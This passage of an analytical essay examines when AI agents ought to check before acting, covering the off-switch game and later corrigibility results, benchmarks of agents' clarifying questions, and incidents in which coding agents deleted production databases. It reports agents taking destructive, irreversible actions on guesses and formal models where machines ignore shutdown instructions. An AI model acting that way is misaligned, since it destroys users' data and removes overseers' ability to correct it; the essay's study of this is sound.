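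Even with accurate scores, training for the highest average involves a further choice about risk. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks whether an artificial agent should act as a proxy for its user or for people who control many such agents, such as designers and regulators. Individuals are often averse to risk, and Thoma thinks this is not always irrational or immoral, so an agent acting for its user should share that aversion, or at least let the user set its attitude to risk. For a designer, each choice is one of many similar ones. Thoma argues that an agent acting for the designer should therefore be risk-neutral, weighing outcomes only by their value and probability, because this will almost certainly produce a better total.

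The deletion agent would face this conflict if its chance of error were 0.05%. Deleting without asking would be worth about 9.5, and asking about 9. Over 100,000 such deletions, an agent that never asked would produce about 50,000 more in total value than one that always asked, but about 50 companies would lose records they needed. Any of the 100,000 companies might reasonably prefer to be asked. The prospective view doesn't require risk neutrality, so a prospectivist can take either side. A developer who trains the agent for the highest average score has sided with the designer, perhaps without noticing.

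### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper on AI safety, contains a formal result about when a machine gains by letting a person decide. The researchers asked whether a machine would let someone switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. They therefore considered a machine that aims to satisfy a person's preferences but is uncertain what they are.

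In their game, the machine is considering an action worth U to the person, where U may be positive or negative. Acting at once yields U, and switching itself off yields 0. The machine can also defer by telling the person what it proposes and waiting. She then either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the machine off, which yields 0. She knows U and chooses rationally, so she allows the action unless U is negative.

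The result takes a few lines to derive:

1. Let G be the machine's expected gain from the action, which is the probability that U is positive multiplied by the average of U in those cases.
2. Let L be its expected loss, which is the probability that U is negative multiplied by the average size of the loss in those cases.
3. Acting at once brings both the gains and the losses, so its expected value is G − L.
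4. Switching itself off has a value of 0.
5. If the machine defers, the person allows the good actions and stops the bad ones, so the expected value is G.
6. Deferring is therefore better than acting by L and better than switching off by G. Its advantage over the better of these two options is whichever of G and L is smaller.

Neither G nor L can be negative, so the machine never does worse by deferring. It does strictly better if it gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. In the deletion example, G is 0.97 × 10 = 9.7 and L is 0.03 × 1,000 = 30, so the advantage of deferring is 9.7. This is also the value of information, since an agent that couldn't ask would do best to leave the files alone, which is worth 0.

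Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to Good's theorem. The machine learns from the person's answer whether U is positive, and she makes the decision the machine would make if it knew this. The argument holds even if the machine is highly confident, although the advantage of deferring gets smaller as L shrinks. An agent that was 99.95% sure of its files would gain only 0.5 by deferring.

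Deferring has no downside in this game, so the objective view permits it too, just as it would permit Jill to run a perfect test with no drawbacks.

### Questions that cost something and answers that mislead

The result depends on several assumptions that later writers have tried dropping. The game belongs to a framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a machine learns what a person wants by observing and interacting with her. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that answering questions takes people time and effort. It describes a household robot that asks whether to switch itself off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a couch cushion. Such a robot would be safe but practically useless. The best robot would ask only when the answer was worth the trouble, and would sometimes act without asking while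 slightly unsure. The prospective view implies the same about Jill's test.

An AI agent could also lose something by waiting for an answer if a rival might act in the meantime, even if replying were no burden to the person. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether agents still have an incentive to defer when several are operating at once.

The game also assumes that the person never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drop this assumption themselves, with the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They work out the machine's incentive to defer when its estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring is then

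σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action with value U, and π′(U) measures how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better. C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is what the machine gains because her decisions depend on how good the action is, and the second is what it would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. A machine that is nearly certain (low σ²) and has an unreliable supervisor (low π′) does better not to defer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that a machine dealing with an imperfectly rational person will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

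Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives an example in which slightly unreliable answers make it better to act without asking. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. If Alice's answer is always accurate, asking first has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because the booking has a 90% chance of being good for her and is then worth 45 on average. But if she gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2% of the time, perhaps because Rob mishears her or she misjudges her own wishes, Rob does better to book without asking.

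Neth uses the example to distinguish deferring from learning. If Alice's answers are wrong 2% of the time and she says no, there is still about a 16% chance that she would like the hotel. On average she would gain 45 if she liked it and lose only 5 if she didn't, so booking is still worth about 2.8. Rob would therefore book the hotel whatever she said. He loses nothing by listening to her, as Good's theorem implies, and loses something only if he has to do what she says.

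The deletion example turns out differently because mistakes do so much harm. Suppose the employee is also wrong 2% of the time, and she says no. There is still about a 40% chance that the files are the right ones, but deleting them has an expected value of about −598, so the agent does best to obey her. If she were wrong more than about 22% of the time, the agent would do best to leave the files alone without asking.

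This gives some support to Thorstad's argument, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), that a person's request to shut down is credible evidence that carrying on might be catastrophic. Because a catastrophe would be so bad, he thinks, many machines would then favour shutting down. Anyone who predicts otherwise must argue that machines will be badly confused about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state those preferences emphatically.

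Neth replies to this kind of argument that ignoring a misleading answer may be sensible if the machine's starting probabilities are reasonable, but could be disastrous if they are strange. In an example Neth takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a plan to stop climate change would also turn the sky permanently orange. A machine that was confident enough in the plan, and doubtful enough about people's answers, might carry it out without asking. The original proposal was attractive because designers don't know how to write down human preferences correctly, but Neth thinks writing down the correct probabilities is presumably just as hard.

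People may also lack information that the machine has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give an example in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. A person wants to delete some files, and only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code it has found is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

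| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks for permission, the person does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking, because that code can do little harm, and asks only about modern code, the average payoff rises to 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational.

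She has to answer yes or no without knowing what the assistant knows. If it could tell her which kind of code it had found, she could make the right choice in every case, and asking would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if either side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make the whole decision. Limited communication is less dependable, and can even make the best assistant defer less often than it would with no communication. So "Shall I delete these files?" may be a poor question for the deletion agent to ask if the employee can't see which files they are.

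### Whose probabilities count

In the deletion example, the agent's estimate of 97% was accurate. Suppose instead that the agent is 99.95% confident that it has the right files, but is right only 97% of the time when it is that confident. By its own estimate, deleting the files is worth about 9.5 and asking is worth about 9, so it deletes them without asking. Deleting them is actually worth −20.3 on average.

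If the estimate counts as the agent's belief, the subjective view implies that deleting the files is right. The objective view implies that it is right in 97 cases out of 100. What the prospective view implies depends on whose probabilities are used. On Mason's version, which uses reasonable probability estimates, the agent ought to ask if its evidence supports only 97%. Zimmerman's later version, which counts only justified degrees of belief, is hard to apply to a figure produced by training, particularly if the agent has no record of how accurate its earlier estimates were.

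The agent can't discover the problem by repeating its calculation, because it would start from the same wrong number. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident machine will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. In their model, a machine produces the most value when it is exactly as uncertain as its evidence warrants. An agent that trusts a bad estimate won't ask the employee, but asking about everything would waste her time.

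Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how an error in a machine's starting assumptions can remove its reason to obey a shutdown instruction. In his game, a programming mistake makes 10% of machines count a loss of 50 as a large gain. The loss is possible in half of all plays, independently of the mistake. A faulty machine assigns zero probability to being faulty, so an instruction to shut down can't persuade it that anything is wrong, and it carries on. The loss therefore occurs in 5% of plays, which averages to a loss of 2.5 per play. Since no play can gain more than 2, the game has a negative expected value whatever the person does.

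If the programmers instead hard-code the machine to obey the shutdown instruction, the person can get an average of 0.9. Carey therefore thinks that obedience to such an instruction should depend on one small, verified part of the program rather than on the accuracy of all the machine's probabilities. But he also shows that a faulty machine may find a way to avoid the situations in which the instruction applies, so this solution is incomplete.

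The same reasoning supports a fixed rule for the deletion agent, such as always asking before it deletes anything that has no copy. A developer with records of many past deletions can see that the agent is right 97% of the time when it reports 99.95% confidence. On her evidence, requiring the agent to ask is worth 8.7 per case, and letting it trust its own estimate is worth −20.3. The prospective view therefore implies that she ought to install the rule, whatever it implies the agent ought to do. Karhu and Francis make a related point about self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Ignorance of who will be harmed and who will benefit can justify a choice when someone programs the system, but an agent could not use that justification when the system later acts.

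The agent could also allow for mistakes in its own estimate. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that its method of estimating is unreliable, and that if so, the files would be the wrong ones 10% of the time. This doubt raises its overall chance of error from 0.05% to about 0.15%, which is above the 0.1% threshold, so it ought to ask.

Sometimes the agent may be able to settle the matter without asking anyone, by using a tool call (a request to another program) to look up which records the company has to keep. Suppose the lookup is perfectly reliable and lowers the value of the outcome by only 0.01. The agent then ought to make the call if its chance of error is more than 1 in 100,000. Even the overconfident agent would make the call, because it estimates its chance of error at 1 in 2,000. The less a check lowers the value of the outcome, the less it matters whose probabilities the agent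 uses.

Tool calls also make it harder to distinguish the evidence an agent holds from the evidence it could obtain. If the list is in the text the agent is already processing, the agent seems to hold that evidence even if it hasn't used it. If the list is in a database that the agent could search in a fraction of a second, the evidence is obtainable but not held. A prospectivist doesn't need a precise boundary, since the agent ought to use the list if it has it and look it up if it doesn't.

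## When current AI agents check, and how they are judged

Since 2025, several research groups have measured whether AI agents check before they act. In these agents, a language model chooses the commands. The researchers usually take a task that the agents can complete, remove some information from the instructions, and record whether the agents ask for it or carry on without it.

### Agents with incomplete instructions

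Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, used 500 issue reports from real software projects, each with tests that show whether a repair works. They had a language model shorten each report, leaving out important details. Each agent worked in three settings: with the full report, with the shortened report and nobody to ask, and with the shortened report and a simulated user. The simulated user was a second language model that had the full report and answered only from it. In the third setting, the researchers required the agents to ask questions, because they otherwise hardly ever did.

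Asking questions raised the share of issues that the agents repaired by as much as 74%. With the shortened report and a user to question, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 came closest to its success rate with the full report, reaching 89% of it, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The simulated user may, however, have been more cooperative than real people are.

In a second experiment, the agents could choose whether to ask questions. They received a full or a shortened report, and an instruction that allowed questions, encouraged them, or described them as critical to success. In the table, a needless question is one asked about a full report, and a missed question is a failure to ask about a shortened one.

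| Model | Needless, if questions are allowed | Missed, if questions are allowed | Needless, if questions are "critical" | Missed, if questions are "critical" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer mistakes of both kinds under the strongest instruction. Claude Sonnet 3.5 also got better at telling the two kinds of report apart, from 60% to 76% accuracy, but it asked many more needless questions. Llama went from asking about half the time, whatever the report, to asking nearly always. Deepseek asked less the more it was encouraged to ask, and Qwen never asked.

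Some agents could fill the gaps themselves, so these percentages don't exactly measure how often the agents should have asked. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the code, and Qwen sometimes relied on what it had learned in training. But requiring the agents to ask questions significantly raised every model's success rate, so on average the agents that didn't ask were missing useful information.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested five newer models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, each in four harnesses (the software that passes a model its instructions and carries out its commands). They adapted 48 computer tasks, then blurred or removed one kind of information at a time: the goal, the context the agent needed (such as which data source to use), or the constraints, meaning what it must not do. This took 20,160 runs. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated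 what answers would have achieved. When an agent asked a question, they replaced that run's result with the average result of the same model and harness on the same task with full instructions.

| What the instructions lacked | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both | Did both, if questions had been answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
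| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the goal was missing, answering agents' questions would have tripled the success rate, because they often stopped to ask. When the constraints were missing, agents finished as many tasks as usual but broke a rule in 95% of runs. Since none of these runs succeeded, the estimated gain of 3.2 points from answering agents' questions implies that they asked in only about 4% of them. Agents seem to ask when missing information stops them from working, but seldom when it would show that they are breaking a rule.

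This reflects less badly on the agents than it seems to, because an agent that has no sign of a restriction has no reason to ask about one, like a Dr Jill who has never heard of the test. The fairer comparison is the condition in which the instructions mentioned a restriction but left its scope unclear. Agents then had a reason to ask, but they still broke the rules in more than half the runs. They asked few questions, and answers to those would have raised success only from 33.7% to 36.8%.

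How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three, averaged over the five models. A developer can therefore change how often an agent asks without retraining the model.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied the damage agents do by guessing. They wrote 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of code, and based each on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. Every task came in 32 wordings, which varied how clearly the instruction stated the action, how precisely it identified the object ("the old one" might fit several), and whether the action affected a contained system or a shared one where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it.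 The files and the right answer stayed the same across all 32.

The researchers tested the coding agents Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI) and OpenCode in five combinations of agent and model. Among runs in which the agent acted, between 55.8% and 67.8% changed the wrong object, did more than the task required, or both. Only one wording in 32 was fully explicit, so these rates don't show how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. Comparing the wordings is more informative. Vague targets led to many more wrong actions, but warnings that a mistake would be widespread and irreversible barely reduced the agents' willingness to act.

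An agent that chose by expected value would need more confidence before acting when a mistake would do more harm. The researchers had switched off the setting that makes an agent wait for a person's approval, so only the agent's own choice of commands could keep a vague instruction from leading to a deletion.

### Choosing questions by expected value

Some researchers have tried to build the missing calculation into the agent. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, describe a method that needs no further training. Before each step, the agent does the following:

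1. The language model gives a probability for each thing that the user might want.
2. For each question it could ask, the model predicts the possible answers and how likely each one is.
3. For each answer, the model revises its probabilities, and the program finds the value of the best action on the revised figures.
4. The program averages these values over the possible answers, then subtracts the value of the best action available now and a fixed cost for asking.
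5. The agent asks the question with the highest result if that result is above zero, and otherwise acts.

This is the calculation Jill did for her test, with a language model supplying the probabilities. The researchers tested it with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, choosing a flight and shopping online. The rival methods, which the researchers tuned separately for each task and cost, included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's reported confidence was high enough. The new method matched or beat the best of them in 18 of 20 conditions. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores on a mixture of the animal and disease tasks.

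| Cost of each question | Best rival method | Expected-value method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0.00 (never asking) | −0.96 |

The method's largest gain is 1.36 points, at a cost of 0.05. At the two highest costs it falls behind, and at 0.20 it does worse than an agent that never asks. With accurate probabilities, the agent shouldn't do worse on average, since it would ask only when the answer was worth more than the cost of asking. The most likely explanation is that the model overestimated what it would learn. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals and less so for diseases.

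The method responds to stakes. Correctly identifying an animal was worth 1 and a correct diagnosis 10, with the same penalty per question. The agent kept asking about diseases for several rounds after the confidence rule had stopped. A confidence rule can't adapt like this, because a 90% threshold stays the same whether a mistake is trivial or fatal.

Its main weakness as a decision procedure is that it values questions one at a time, so it could miss two that are useless separately but useful together, like Jill's pair of 90% tests. It also treats every interruption as equally disruptive. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of long tasks, treats the timing of a question as part of its value, because older research found that the effect of an interruption depends on when it comes and that people take time to recover from a badly timed one.

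Another approach is to choose the question that reduces uncertainty most. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares an agent that does this with one that asks only if asking, even with its drawbacks counted, is worth more than acting at once. The two rules can give different results, as they would for Jill's 90% test, which greatly reduces her uncertainty without changing her choice.

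A question also doesn't help if the user can't answer it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies which missing information most affects success in programming tasks and which questions users can answer. In the *Ambig-SWE* experiments, Deepseek-v2 asked about details of the code that a user wouldn't know. The Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 got almost as much information from about four questions per issue as Qwen got from six. On the prospective view, it is right to read the code before asking, since looking something up there doesn't burden the user.

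### The loss of a course database

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026), Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course provider DataTalks.Club, describes how an agent deleted the course platform's data. He was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He managed his systems with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and records them in a state file. Claude had advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he refused because combining them would save him perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

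On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev let Claude Code run Terraform on a new computer, forgetting that the state file was still on his old one. Without the file, Terraform began to create everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it. He then told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. While it worked, he copied the old Terraform folder across and pointed the agent to it, so that it could compare the two sets of resources.

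The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then said it would use Terraform's "destroy" command because that would be cleaner than deleting the resources one by one. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it go ahead. The command deleted the platform's database, with two and a half years of students' homework and projects, along with the automatic backups he could see. AWS support found a copy he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

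Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reported the case as one of several. In another, the founder of PocketOS asked an agent why it had deleted the company's database. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* quotes the agent's reply, "I guessed instead of verifying". Such a reply is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because the agent produced it afterwards, when asked. Grigorev's account is more useful because it gives the sequence of commands.

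On the objective view, the "destroy" command was wrong because of its actual consequences. AWS still had a copy, which neither Grigorev nor the agent could have known, and without that copy the same command would have been far more wrong.

On the prospective view, the command was wrong whether or not the copy existed. Grigorev had told the agent to spare the existing systems, and the agent had just replaced the file that determined what Terraform would delete. The agent could first have had Terraform list what would be deleted, and the list would have included the course database. A check that takes so little effort is worth making even if the chance of a mistake is tiny. If everything in the files the agent had unpacked counts as its evidence, it hardly needed a new check, because it could have used the information in those files. Under Zimmerman's later standard, which counts only evidence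 the agent has made use of, it is harder to say what the agent's evidence supported, but the agent still had reason to check the list.

The subjective view is the most lenient. If the agent's announcement expressed a belief that only duplicates would be deleted, then the command was right by that standard. So was Grigorev's decision to let it run, since he believed the same thing. But he writes "This incident was my fault", and the faults he lists are mostly checks he had skipped earlier. He had delegated the review of Terraform's plans to the agent, and he had never fully tested whether he could restore his backups. Similarly, a prospectivist would say that a doctor who skips a test in the morning and has to choose without it in the afternoon was at fault for skipping the test.

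Suppose instead that Grigorev had already moved the courses elsewhere and no longer needed the old database, but hadn't told the agent. The objective view now implies that the "destroy" command was right, and slightly better than listing the resources first, because it saved a minute. The prospective verdict doesn't change, because the agent's evidence is the same. Someone who read the record of that evening would presumably still want to change the agent's behaviour. An objectivist can agree, since the habit of not checking would do harm on other evenings, but she has to say that the agent acted rightly this time.

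### Fixed rules and rules that weigh

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The version of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) tells the model to reduce the risk of misreading a user's aims by considering which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and by asking clarifying questions "as appropriate". It also recommends controlling side effects and expressing uncertainty to limit mistakes in carrying out a task. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that an agent with incomplete instructions should fill in details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world.

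These rules are close to the prospective view. They direct attention to how likely an assumption is to be wrong and how much harm it could do, and "as appropriate" lets the model consider the downsides of asking. But they set no threshold, so their effect depends on the model's judgment. The models that Ji and colleagues tested mostly did not become more cautious when a mistake would be irreversible, so a general instruction to weigh the consequences may not be enough.

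Anthropic's constitution requires Claude to be broadly safe, which means not undermining appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI. This requirement is fixed in form, since it doesn't call for Claude to weigh the benefits of undermining those mechanisms. It applies to checks that people have already set up, such as requests for approval, but doesn't by itself settle when an agent should start a check. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. In Claude Code's default settings, a person has to approve each action.

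After losing his database, Grigorev made a stricter rule of his own. He now reviews every plan and runs every destructive command himself.

| Rule | What calls for a check | What the rule weighs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | An action that depends on assumptions about the user's aims | Probability and harm, by the model's judgement |
| Anthropic's training aim | An ambiguous task | Probability only, as stated |
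| Claude Code's default setting | Any action | Nothing: fixed |
| Grigorev's new rule | Any Terraform command | Nothing: fixed |
| Dong and colleagues' method | A question worth more than it costs | Probability, value and cost, by calculation |

A fixed rule can still be the best choice on the prospective view, as in the deletion example, and Grigorev had good reason to distrust the agent's judgement. The rule-maker must then decide how widely to apply the rule. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built, and judged only 0.8% irreversible. Requiring approval for those alone would interrupt somebody about once in 125 actions. This assumes software can pick out the irreversible actions reliably. Anthropic used Claude to classify them, and couldn't always tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

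### Approvals without reading

Claude Code sometimes stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Cosmic, a software vendor that wrote about Anthropic's data, reports that the agent asked questions in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%. Anthropic sorted the reasons for half a million stops. The most common, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 13% were to clarify a vague request, and only 11% were to get approval before an action.

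These figures don't show whether the agent stopped at the right moments, as Anthropic points out. Asking for approval rarely might be sensible if few actions are dangerous, or it might be the same weakness that Huang and colleagues found with unclear constraints.

Checking too often adds work and can make people stop paying attention. When Claude Sonnet 4 could question a user in the *Ambig-SWE* experiments, it took 75 steps on average instead of 65, though it repaired more. Ji and colleagues report that Anthropic found users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests, and that the company introduced a more automatic mode in response to "approval fatigue". The 93% doesn't prove that people approve without reading, because most of the requests may have deserved approval. But approval works as a check only if the person would have refused a bad request. In the deletion example, if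 an employee approves every correct request, asking her is better than leaving the files alone only if she also catches more than about 71% of the wrong ones.

Anthropic found that users let Claude Code act without any approval more often as they gained experience, in about 20% of sessions for people with fewer than 50 sessions and more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

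Watching works well for mistakes that people can reverse. Grigorev stopped Terraform while it was creating duplicates, and the only harm was some cleanup. He was also watching when the agent announced the "destroy" command, but he hadn't seen the agent replace the state file, so he saw no reason to object. For an irreversible step, a useful request for approval would have to include the fact that matters, in this case the list of what the command would delete.

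### What benchmarks reward

An agent's benchmark scores alone may not show whether it checks. In *AM-Bench*, a run succeeds if the agent finishes the task and obeys the constraints. An agent that stops to ask gets no reply, so it leaves the task unfinished and fails, just like an agent that gives up, while a lucky guess succeeds. Huang and colleagues recognise that waiting for an answer can be appropriate, so they report separately how often agents ask.

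They also count it as a violation when an agent breaks a constraint that its instructions never mentioned. This standard is objective because it depends on facts outside the agent's evidence. It is useful to a company that wants to know how much harm an agent would do with careless instructions. But it is too harsh as a verdict on the agent's decision, unless something in the instructions or the tools suggested that a restriction might exist.

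Huang and colleagues compare nine benchmarks, including their own, and list only ToolEmu as counting clarification requests toward the score. Ji and colleagues' benchmark reports these requests separately from harmful actions. Four others let the agent ask a user questions and continue with the answers. One of these, *LHAW* (2026), removes details from long tasks that models have shown they can complete, so that a failure is more likely to come from the missing detail than from a lack of skill.

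Letting the agent continue is a better way to credit a justified check, because a good question then improves the result and so the score. But it can also give too much credit for asking. In the *Ambig-SWE* repair experiment, the score was the share of issues repaired, so an agent that asked six questions when four were enough lost no points for the extra two. Dong and colleagues avoid this by subtracting a penalty for every question, so an agent that asks needlessly scores worse than one that acts without asking.

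None of this deals with lucky guesses. Ji and colleagues compare the state of the system before and after each run, and count the run as a safe success if the agent did the intended thing to the intended object and nothing else. If an instruction to delete "the old one" fits three objects, an agent that guesses right gets full credit and an agent that asks doesn't. On the prospective view, asking would be better than guessing whenever a wrong deletion was serious enough.

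Repeating the runs helps a little. Huang and colleagues ran every task three times. With incomplete instructions, one DeepSeek model succeeded at least once on 39.9% of tasks but all three times on only 11.0%, so much of its success was not repeatable. But an agent that always makes the same guess will pass all three times if the guess happens to be right, so consistent success isn't evidence that it had good grounds.

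Ji and colleagues keep the right answer fixed and change the wording of the instruction. A better test would also keep the wording fixed and change which object is the right one, which the agent can't see, so that any guess that was right in one version would be wrong in another. If the penalty for deleting the wrong object were heavy enough and someone were available to answer questions, an agent that asked would then score better on average than one that guessed.
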